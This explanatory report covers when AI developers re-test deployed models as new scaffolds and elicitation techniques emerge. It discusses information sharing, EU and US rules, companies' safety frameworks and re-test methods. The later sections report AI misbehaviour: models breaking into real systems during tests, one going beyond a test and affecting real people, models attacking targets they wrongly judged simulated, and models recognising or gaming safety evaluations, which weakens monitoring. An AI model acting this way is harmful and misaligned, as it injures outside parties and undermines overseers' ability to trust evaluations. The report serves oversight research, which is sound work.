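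A developer couldn't update its assessment from the warning alone, because Martin's account gives no success rates and doesn't identify the models behind the attacks. The warning also came up to twelve weeks after the rise began, although the NCSC may have told some companies privately before then. The NCSC's observation that the scaffolds are noisy and easy to detect may soon be out of date, since the agency expects that later ones could be quieter.

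### The cryptography disclosures

A few days later the US government disclosed a much more sensitive case. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, three US agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

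In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind some existing methods, and the newer standards don't share them. Both companies told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They plan to move their own systems to the newer methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

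The warning reached other companies in stages. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as writing that his company had received a briefing but couldn't give all the details. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, then issued a joint appeal to adopt post-quantum encryption. Everyone else had to act on incomplete information. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect much of the internet. In its guidance, however, the NSA allows larger versions of RSA as a stopgap and does not say that anyone has broken the methods it tells operators to remove.

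Withholding the details is reasonable here, because a defender can replace a vulnerable method without knowing how the attack works. But an AI developer that wants to test its own model now knows only that some models can find weaknesses of this kind, not which prompts, tools or token budgets they needed. Anthropic and OpenAI are also keeping the exact dates of discovery secret, so outsiders can't calculate how long after discovery the warning came.

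The discoveries came from unreleased models, so they aren't evidence that a new technique improved an old model. They raise the question of whether released models could find the same weaknesses with enough computation. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial models to stop them helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Neither company mentions re-testing a released model for this ability, though either may have done so.

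### From one company's discovery to another's test

Much of the delay in sharing a technique can come after the first company has noticed it. In a hypothetical case, criminals start using a private scaffold with Company A's model on day 0, and Company B sells a similarly capable model.

| Step | Days needed | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|
| A's usage monitoring notices the scaffold | 14 | 14 |
| A investigates and bans the accounts | 10 | 24 |
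| A rebuilds the scaffold and measures the gain | 7 | 31 |
| A's lawyers and security staff decide what to share | 14 | 45 |
| B's security team reads the report and passes it to evaluators | 5 | 50 |
| B adapts the scaffold to its own model | 7 | 57 |
| B repeats its cyberattack evaluation | 7 | 64 |

The attackers lose their accounts on day 24 and may switch to B's model the same day. B finishes its test 40 days later. If A uses a strict marking, B may lose more time, because B would need permission before giving the scaffold to outside testers.

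A could shorten the delay by sending the information in two parts. On day 24 it could send B the attackers' payment cards and network addresses as ordinary indicators, which B's software can check immediately. This would gain time but not solve the problem, because the attackers may open new accounts. A could also send a short description of the scaffold before measuring its effect. If the companies had agreed on a standard form that needed only three days of review, B would receive the description on day 27 and finish its test on day 46, 18 days sooner.

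Early warnings will sometimes be wrong. If only one in three describes a scaffold that helps, B will spend 42 days, or three 14-day efforts, for each useful result. That may be acceptable when the warnings concern cyberattacks or biological weapons. For less dangerous abilities, B could wait for A's measurements.

### Obstacles and possible remedies

Legal worries probably account for much of the review time. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a meeting where AI companies compare test results could look like one where they coordinate product releases. The forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, and its narrow categories help. Companies could also reduce their legal risk by sharing the technique and then deciding separately how to respond, because a joint decision to delay or withdraw products is riskier than a warning.

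A US law from 2015 gives companies some protection from antitrust claims and other lawsuits when they share indicators of cyber threats. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that the law was close to expiring in November 2026, when infrastructure groups asked Congress to renew it for ten years. Renewal would continue to protect companies that share attackers' addresses and perhaps those that share jailbreaks, since the law covers methods of defeating security controls. The law would be harder to apply to a finding that a model can help design a pathogen. Companies would need either a separate protection for such findings or clear guidance from competition authorities.

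Governments can also reduce the legal protection for sharing information. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes a new US council where government and industry can hold discussions, but without the liability protections its predecessor had. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said those protections had allowed candid conversations about vulnerabilities. The concern is reasonable, although industry groups have an interest in asking for broad protection. An exemption limited to safety information would remove most of the legal risk without letting rivals discuss prices or release dates.

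Trade secrets are a harder problem when the scaffold belongs to a customer. Company A may have no right to give an honest security firm's software to Company B. Company A could describe the general design, such as several copies of a model checking one another's work, and report how much the scaffold helped, but B would have to guess the rest and might build a weaker version. Alternatively, a government institute could run the original scaffold on B's model and tell B only the results. This would protect the customer's secret, provided the customer agreed and the institute had access to both the scaffold and the model.

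The same arrangement could limit the spread of dangerous detail. Every extra person who holds a working attack tool could leak it, but evaluators can't reproduce a result from a vague description. Some tools are too sensitive to publish, so the forum already plans to share them with selected organisations. All members could receive a summary of a scaffold, while only named evaluators would receive its code.

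These arrangements do not cover developers outside the forum. The forum intends to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers, but the attackers in the NCSC's warning used cheap open models, and developers such as Z.AI and Alibaba, which release strong open-weight models, are not among the six firms. A US company may be unwilling or unable to send a Chinese developer details of an attack technique. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so a forum member or an institute could run the test itself and warn defenders, even if the developer never saw the scaffold.

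Members also have a reason to receive information without contributing any. Suppose a company that shares one technique loses 3 units of value in staff time and competitive advantage, while each of the other five members gains 2. If all six members share a technique, each gains 10 units and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. A company that shares nothing while the others share gains 10. If every company withholds its technique for this reason, none of them gains anything.

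Companies that deal with one another for years can discourage free-riding by withholding information from a member that never contributes. But exclusion makes the public less safe, because the excluded company's model goes untested and attackers can move to it. A better arrangement might give urgent warnings to every developer and reserve conveniences, such as shared datasets and testing tools, for those that contribute. Members would also need to see how much each company had shared.

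### Whether sharing has led to a re-test

No public evidence shows that intelligence from another organisation led a developer to re-assess a model already in use. The forum's May brief comes closest, reporting "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it names no model, technique or test. The evaluation datasets the forum developed could have led to new tests, and members may well have run those tests on released models without announcing it.

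Developers could supply this evidence without revealing a technique. When a company re-tests a released model because of a warning, it could publish when it received the warning, what kind of ability it tested, when it finished and whether the result changed its assessment. A re-test that found no important gain would also be worth reporting, because it would show that the warning reached the people who evaluate the model.

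## Deciding when a deployed model must be tested again

Someone has to decide whether a warning about a new technique should lead to a re-test. A full re-test can take weeks of specialists' time, and any single technique may look too minor to justify one. Developers and regulators have therefore tried to define in advance the conditions, which they call trigger points, that oblige a developer to test a released model again.

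### Dates, changes and outside events

A calendar trigger requires a test at fixed intervals, so it works even if nobody has noticed a change. If testers update their methods each time, they may include a scaffold that the monitoring team overlooked. But if they repeat the previous test with the same scaffold on unchanged weights, they will get much the same result. Calendar triggers are also slow. If tests are six months apart, a technique that appears at a random time will go untested for three months on average.

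Shorter intervals can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first safety policy set a three-month interval. In an October 2024 review on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best. The delay hardly mattered, but the missing techniques could have made the model look weaker than it was, although Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its abilities was low. Anthropic then doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushing the work.

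A change trigger applies when the developer changes the model or the terms on which people use it, for example by training it further, connecting it to a new tool or opening it to the public. The developer plans these changes, so it can finish the test before customers see them. A change trigger does not cover scaffolds that outsiders build.

An event trigger prompts a retest when something happens outside the company, such as the publication of a technique, an attack or a warning from another developer. It is the most direct response to a new technique, but it works only if the developer hears about the event and judges it important. Because the company may lose money if its staff judge an event important, a numerical rule is safer than a promise to consider each case.

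| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A full test every six months | Techniques that spread between tests |
| Change | A test before the developer adds web search | Scaffolds that outsiders build |
| Event | A test after a large gain on a public benchmark | Techniques that nobody reports, and small gains that add up |

A developer needs all three because each covers some of what the others miss. Even with all three, it needs a safety margin for techniques that stay secret.

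### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's July 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains detailed rules on when to re-assess a released model. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to companies whose models could pose "systemic risks", meaning harm on a very large scale. The chapter's lead drafters gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

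Under Measure 1.2, companies run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points throughout a model's life. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Each company chooses its own trigger points and must describe and justify them in its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks. The Code's examples include time, user access, the computation a model uses when it runs, and its "affordances", such as the tools it can reach. Separately, a company must take account of serious incidents and of what it learns from monitoring the model after release. If any of this evidence is worrying enough, the company widens the assessment or repeats it in full.

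In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". Reuse saves work, but a company could also use this rule to avoid repeating a test whose result is out of date.

Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. It lists eleven example methods, which include most of the sources of warning that Goemans and colleagues proposed:

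- setting up public leaderboards and evaluations run by the community;
- watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use;
- logging and analysing the model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy;
- collecting feedback from users and reports of serious incidents.

Companies must take these examples into account but don't have to use every one. The same measure of the Code requires companies to gather information about the model's capabilities, so they must look for more than misuse, even though they could read "patterns of use" in the item on forums and repositories as covering misuse alone.

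The measure also gives outsiders a way to find new techniques. Companies must offer enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. If an evaluator follows the company's disclosure policy, the company normally can't delay publication of the evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days. A company doesn't have to give this access if the model counts as no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment.

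Measure 4.1 requires a company to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", tests that fail to bring out a model's full capabilities, and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't set the margin's size, and there may be no good basis for doing so yet. Anthropic's early policy set a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in algorithms. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation could not support a precise number. Without a number, outsiders can't tell when later techniques have used up the margin.

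### When a company must update its report

Before releasing a model, a company sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions could be precise event triggers, such as a given gain on a named benchmark, or they could be too vague to act on.

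Measure 7.6 requires an update, supported by a new full assessment, when the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its explanation "has been materially undermined". One example of such grounds is a material change in the model's capabilities through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Others are a change in how people build the model into larger systems, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and a development that casts doubt on the original tests. A new technique, such as a scaffold that takes a released model well past its tested ability, could fall under several of these.

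If the company plans the change, it must finish the assessment before making the change available. If somebody else invents a technique that requires an assessment, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it after becoming aware of the problem. This gives the company some incentive not to search thoroughly for such problems, although the duty to monitor is meant to prevent this.

There is a calendar rule as well. A company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with three exceptions:

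- the model's capabilities, behaviour and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every risk.

The exception for unchanged capabilities is the most troublesome. A company might claim it because the model's weights are the same, but under the Code, new tools and larger run-time budgets can also change capabilities. To use the exception honestly, the company would need monitoring or a light test to show that nobody had found a better way to use the model.

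The six-month rule may also rarely apply to companies that release models quickly. Suppose a company releases a model in January and a much stronger one in May. By July, the January model may no longer be among its most capable, so no update is due. Many customers may still use it, and outsiders will have had half a year to learn how to get more out of it. Only the general duty to respond to new grounds would then require another assessment.

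The deadlines for reporting incidents in Measure 9.3 are much more exact. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

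While an incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. None of these deadlines covers re-testing the model, so a company could meet them all and still take months to test the attackers' scaffold.

### What is binding in Europe

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the voluntary Code as a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, whose duties bind companies whether or not they sign the Code. A company may show compliance in another way, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

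Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to a Commission list quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects source documents. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that it would sign and Meta announced that it wouldn't.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model and have a model recalled. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After only four months of enforcement, companies have little precedent for judging how long a "reasonable amount of time" is. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027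 to comply, so the rules apply last to the oldest models, for which people have had the longest to find better techniques.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a model. Each developer decides what counts as substantial and must explain in its framework how it decides. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

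*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Under the law, a firm promise to re-test every six months is enforceable because anyone can check whether six months have passed. A promise to re-test "as appropriate" is much harder to break, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

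New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It likewise requires large developers to publish their safety measures, but gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law makes an outsider's new technique a reason to re-test a model, unless the technique leads to an incident or the developer has promised a re-test in its own framework.

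### What the companies promise

The details therefore depend largely on what each company has written. The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises its commitments. For Google DeepMind and Microsoft, this section uses the wording that Stelling and colleagues quoted from the companies' frameworks in 2025.

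| Company | Operative words | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Calendar |
| OpenAI | "reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges" | Event |
| Google DeepMind | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | Event, at the company's discretion |
| Meta | "a change in circumstances that materially alters our previous risk assessment" | Change or event |
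| Microsoft | "to assess progress in post-training capability enhancements, including fine-tuning and tooling" | Calendar, at least every six months |

Microsoft's promise addresses the problem best. Microsoft requires a new evaluation within a maximum interval and gives improvements in existing models as the reason. Google DeepMind's wording applies to its safety cases and mitigations and commits the company to very little, because "may" and "if deemed necessary" leave open whether and when it will act.

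Anthropic used to have a similar rule in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). A model needed a comprehensive assessment once "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated, or once its performance had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic counted new techniques in months because it had no way to measure their combined effect. Its testers also had to forecast how much elicitation would improve before the next round of testing. Davidson and colleagues' estimates of fivefold gains from single techniques use a slightly different unit, but they suggest that six months of new techniques could easily matter as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute.

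Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the version in force since July, each Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model, including older ones, and gives evaluation results for each. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to repeat those evaluations with the latest techniques before each report. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new scaffold for an existing public model meets neither condition, so Anthropic could wait up to six months to publish a re-assessment, though it may well test the model sooner.

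OpenAI accepts the reasoning behind re-testing. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI combines "Scalable Evaluations", which it can run often, with less frequent but more rigorous "Deep Dives". It introduced the Scalable Evaluations because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. They would also suit re-testing released models. But OpenAI's promise to act on new evidence concerns safeguards, which a company can strengthen without re-measuring the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it assesses externally deployed models under California and EU law.

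Meta addresses scaffolds most directly. It publishes a new report when it releases an existing model with changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities, and its examples include new tools and agent scaffolding. After smaller changes, the model is "presumed to inherit" its earlier risk rating. This avoids a full report for every minor feature, but Meta may not know that a change is minor until it has tested it. The rule covers Meta's own releases, so an outsider's scaffold would require an update only under the general wording about changed circumstances, for which Meta's examples are a major incident and a wider release.

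Meta's testing before release should reduce later surprises, because testers try to allow for the tools and scaffolds already available to the public and give agents a large token budget, in some cases until performance stops improving. The framework also contains a numerical trigger that would be useful after release. If a model solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts each, Meta rates it "high" risk until it has completed harder tests. If a model scored 70% at launch and a public scaffold later raised that to 76%, the same rule would trigger the harder tests only if Meta ran the simple ones again.

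### How reviewers scored the promises

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked down phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

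Four of the criteria bear on re-testing:

| Criterion | Highest scores | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| How often the company evaluates models | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | 7 of 12 |
| Effect of later enhancements on capability | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | 7 of 12 |
| Whether elicitation matches what attackers could do | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | At least 5 of 12 |
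| Tracking changes in outside risk, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | 10 of 12 |

Judging by the scores, companies have thought harder about testing a model well once than about keeping the result up to date. OpenAI scored 90% for elicitation, but no company scored above 50% for dealing with later enhancements. Very few frameworks included a plan to track changes outside the company, even though an event trigger depends on one.

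Anthropic's perfect score for frequency is already out of date. It reflected the company's 2025 policy, which specified both a time interval and an increase in computation as triggers for re-testing. The policy that replaced it sets a reporting interval of three to six months but has no computation trigger for re-testing. Naver, the South Korean company in second place, promised an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

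The study covered only written commitments, and companies may do more or less re-testing than their frameworks require. Stelling and colleagues also judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well for a threshold that it had set too high. But for outsiders who can't see the tests, the written commitment is often the only thing they can hold the company to.

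### Turning a benchmark gain into a decision

None of these rules specifies how large a gain on a public benchmark must be before a re-test is due, but a simple calculation can help. In a hypothetical case, a model scored 45% on a test of dangerous ability, and the developer had set a threshold of 60%, which left a safety margin of 15 percentage points. A new scaffold then raises the same model's score on a public benchmark of 500 tasks from 62% to 71%.

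Simply adding the 9 points to the danger score would give 54%. That works well enough here, but it would take a model that scored 95% to an impossible 104%. Odds avoid the problem. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the calculation assumes that the scaffold multiplies them by the same factor on both tests:

1. On the public benchmark, the odds rise from 0.62/0.38 ≈ 1.63 to 0.71/0.29 ≈ 2.45. The scaffold has multiplied them by about 1.5.
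2. On the danger test, the original odds were 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82. Multiplying by 1.5 gives about 1.23.
3. Converting back, 1.23/(1 + 1.23) ≈ 0.55, so the projected score is 55%.

Statisticians usually do this with the logarithm of the odds, where multiplying by 1.5 becomes adding about 0.41.

The best estimate is therefore 5 points below the threshold, but it doesn't yet allow for sampling error. The standard error of the change in log-odds is

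√(1/(500 × 0.62 × 0.38) + 1/(500 × 0.71 × 0.29)) ≈ 0.135.

The upper end of the 95% range is 0.41 + 1.96 × 0.135 ≈ 0.67, which multiplies the odds by about 1.95. This gives a projected danger score of about 62%, compared with about 49% at the lower end. The developer can't rule out that the model now exceeds the threshold, so a re-test is due.

Using the upper end is deliberately cautious, and it has precedents. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Both companies put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. The case for doing so is even stronger when the only consequence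 is another test.

More detailed data can narrow the range but still leave the result uncertain. If the developer had paired the benchmark results by task and found the same split as in the earlier leaderboard example, the upper end would fall to about 59%, just under the threshold. But the original 45% is also an estimate, and if it came from 100 tasks, allowing for its error as well would raise the upper end to about 65%.

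### When gains don't transfer

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the scaffold helps equally on both tests. The developer can see how much this matters by scaling the gain in log-odds up or down:

| Gain on the danger test, relative to the public benchmark | Projected score | Upper end of range |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 50% | 53% |
| Equal | 55% | 62% |
| One and a half times as large | 60% | 69% |

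Even the upper end stays below the threshold if the gain is half as large, but the best estimate reaches it if the gain is one and a half times as large.

A scaffold will probably raise a model's score less on the danger test than on the public benchmark if the scaffold contains instructions for that benchmark, if the agent looked up the benchmark's answers, or if the original danger test already used a similar technique. The gain may also be smaller if different weaknesses limit the model on the two tests. For example, a scaffold that manages long programming tasks may do little for a model that lacks knowledge of virology.

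The gain could be larger if the original danger test had a fault that the new scaffold avoids, such as a token limit that cut long attempts short. The odds method can also badly underestimate the gain when the original score is very low. For example, it would raise a score of 2% on the danger test only to 3%. If the model had failed because it lacked one necessary tool, a scaffold that supplied the tool might raise the score far more.

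Before committing to a full re-test, a developer can check the assumption by running the new scaffold on a sample of the danger tasks. The Code's lighter-touch evaluations are well suited to this. A clear gain would justify running the full test immediately. If the sample shows little change, the developer should be cautious about skipping the full test, since a few dozen tasks can easily miss a moderate improvement. If the sample has no successes, the scaffold may also not be working with that test.

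Developers should always measure gains from the last full test, because small gains can add up. Suppose three techniques appear over several months and each multiplies the odds by 1.2. Any one of them would raise the example model's score from 45% to about 50%, which may not seem worth a re-test. Together they would multiply the odds by about 1.73 and raise the score to 59%. Techniques often overlap, so the true total is probably lower, but a developer that compares each technique only with the one before would never notice how much of the margin had been used up.

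A developer could include this rule in its Model Report as one of the conditions that would invalidate its safety argument. Under the rule, it would re-test the model whenever the upper end of the projected score, counting every technique since the last full test, reaches the threshold. The AI Office could then check the developer's decision against a number instead of arguing about whether a new scaffold had "materially undermined" the original assessment.

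## Re-testing the model and acting on the result

A re-test resembles the evaluation before release, except that people already depend on the model, so any restriction will take something away from them.

### Running the re-test

The team should first reproduce the technique on the task its inventor used. If the published gain doesn't appear there, the team may have installed something incorrectly, and a low score on the danger test would prove little. It should then try the technique on its own model, because the effect can differ between models. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of proposing research ideas, compared 28 models with and without tools. The tools raised the average score by 0.34, but the weakest quarter of the models lost 0.18 while the strongest quarter gained 0.76.

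Next, the team adapts the technique to the danger test. A scaffold for fixing software may need different tools and instructions before it can attack a network, and the team should develop these changes on practice tasks separate from the test. In their 2024 template, Goemans and colleagues recommend repeatedly revising the set-up until it no longer causes failures and further work brings little improvement. The team also needs a helpful-only version of the model, because a refusal can look like an inability in the final score.

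The test budget should match the resources of the attacker the test represents. In their 2026 paper, Goemans and colleagues write that developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" instead of looking for an absolute limit. A beginner with $1,000 could pay for 100 attempts at about $10 each, the average cost AISI reported for its 50-million-token runs. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. A test that stopped after ten attempts would have only an 18% chance of seeing a success. The 87% figure applies only if the attacker can safely keep trying and can recognise a success.

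The 2024 template allows less thorough elicitation when the attacker being considered has little skill. But once anyone can download a good scaffold, beginners can use it too, so the team should include it in tests for beginners as well as experts. The team should also record scores at several token budgets. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so testing at a single budget would not have shown how much an attacker with a larger one could gain.

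The team then runs the old and new set-ups side by side. Suppose the model that scored 45% against a threshold of 60% gets a full re-test on 100 tasks. It now scores 49% with the old set-up and 58% with the new scaffold. The scaffold accounts for about 9 of the 13 extra points, and the rest comes from chance or another change, such as a repaired task. If the team had not re-run the old set-up, it would have credited the scaffold with all 13 points. The safety decision still depends on the 58% score, whatever caused the increase.

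That score is below the threshold, but its 95% interval runs from about 48% to 68%. To bring the upper end below 60% at the same score, the team would need about 2,300 tasks, and Cybench has only 40. Extra testing therefore won't settle a result this close, so a cautious developer would act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

Before relying on either score, the team reads the transcripts for cheating and for failures caused by the test. Automated readers help, but UK AISI has repeatedly improved its own monitor and still treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. The team also has to make sure it has all the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search left out a set of transcripts that contained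 a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a simpler filter over roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. The 2024 template also includes an independent review of the transcripts.

Those incidents also show that testing a model for danger can itself do damage. In all four, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In a separate AISI test of Mythos 5, evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards used on general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default. A team trying an attacker's scaffold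 should check that the test network is cut off from the internet before starting the model, even if the team then has to supply copies of the websites the scaffold normally uses.

### A changing deployment as a series of fixed ones

A re-test measures what the model can do with the techniques known at the time. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how a developer could still use such tests to manage a deployment that keeps changing. It first considers a deployment in which the model and the ways people use it stay the same. Testers can then estimate the worst that attackers could do by standing in for them, provided the testers have more labour and skill than the attackers. The paper's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists.

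When researchers publish a better scaffold, the deployment changes. Testers can repeat the evaluation with the new scaffold, then treat the deployment as fixed until the next test. This approximation is safe if improvements between tests stay smaller than the safety margin. If a model starts 15 points below its threshold and new techniques add 2 points a month, it reaches the threshold after 7.5 months. If the re-test takes a month and the response another two weeks, the developer has to start the re-test within six months. But improvements come in jumps, so the developer also needs certain events to trigger a re-test.

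The argument is weaker against a government with secret methods, because the testers may lack both its skill and its data. It also assumes that the model stays secure on the developer's servers, so the developer can respond if a test goes badly. That assumption fails if thieves copy the weights or the developer publishes them. If the weights are published, the testers would also have to find the improvements that anyone else might make to the model. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could match the whole machine-learning research community.

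### Models that learn during use

Models that learn from their users would also weaken the argument, because the model itself would change between tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept or correct its suggestions. CodeBot would be harder to fix than a chatbot that looks up notes about earlier conversations, because deleting a note is easy but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

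CodeBot passes its safety tests, then changes in three ways over the next six months. It learns about attacks from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It refuses less often, because most people who object to a refusal turn out to have a legitimate purpose. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and answer them more cautiously. Although nobody has attacked CodeBot, its safety report no longer accurately describes the model.

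A developer could adapt Redwood Research's approach by regularly copying the weights, freezing the copy and testing it. The Initiative raises the concern that a model tested continuously might learn to pass the tests. Testing a frozen copy would avoid this because the copy would not learn. The method is much harder to apply if every customer's copy learns separately. If a developer tested 50 of 1,000 copies at random and found none dangerous, it could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 6% were dangerous, which could still mean dozens of copies.

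The Initiative suggests limits on how far a model may drift before it needs a new evaluation, along with logs of what it has learned. A drift limit requires a measure of change that tracks danger, which is difficult because a little fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour. Another proposal is to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. Researchers don't yet have mature tools for this, and a model with intact refusals could still have gained new abilities. The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off. For now, developers mostly change weights in separate updates, which they can test one at a time.

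### When the model suspects a test

Today's models can already recognise many tests. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people oversee models were weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was, or changed its behaviour as a result.

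Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing an effect on behaviour, because it counts a transcript only if signals inside the model connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such awareness in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

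The 96% figure is only indirectly relevant to capability tests. An alignment evaluation is misleading if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. In a capability test, suspicion matters mainly if the model also holds back, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which AISI repeated the Mythos 5 incident. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated, and attacked them anyway. A belief like that could even make a model try harder in a test than it would for a real attacker.

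A model's belief about what a test measures may affect its results more than its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. These evaluations tested safe behaviour, so a dangerous-capability test might give a different pattern.

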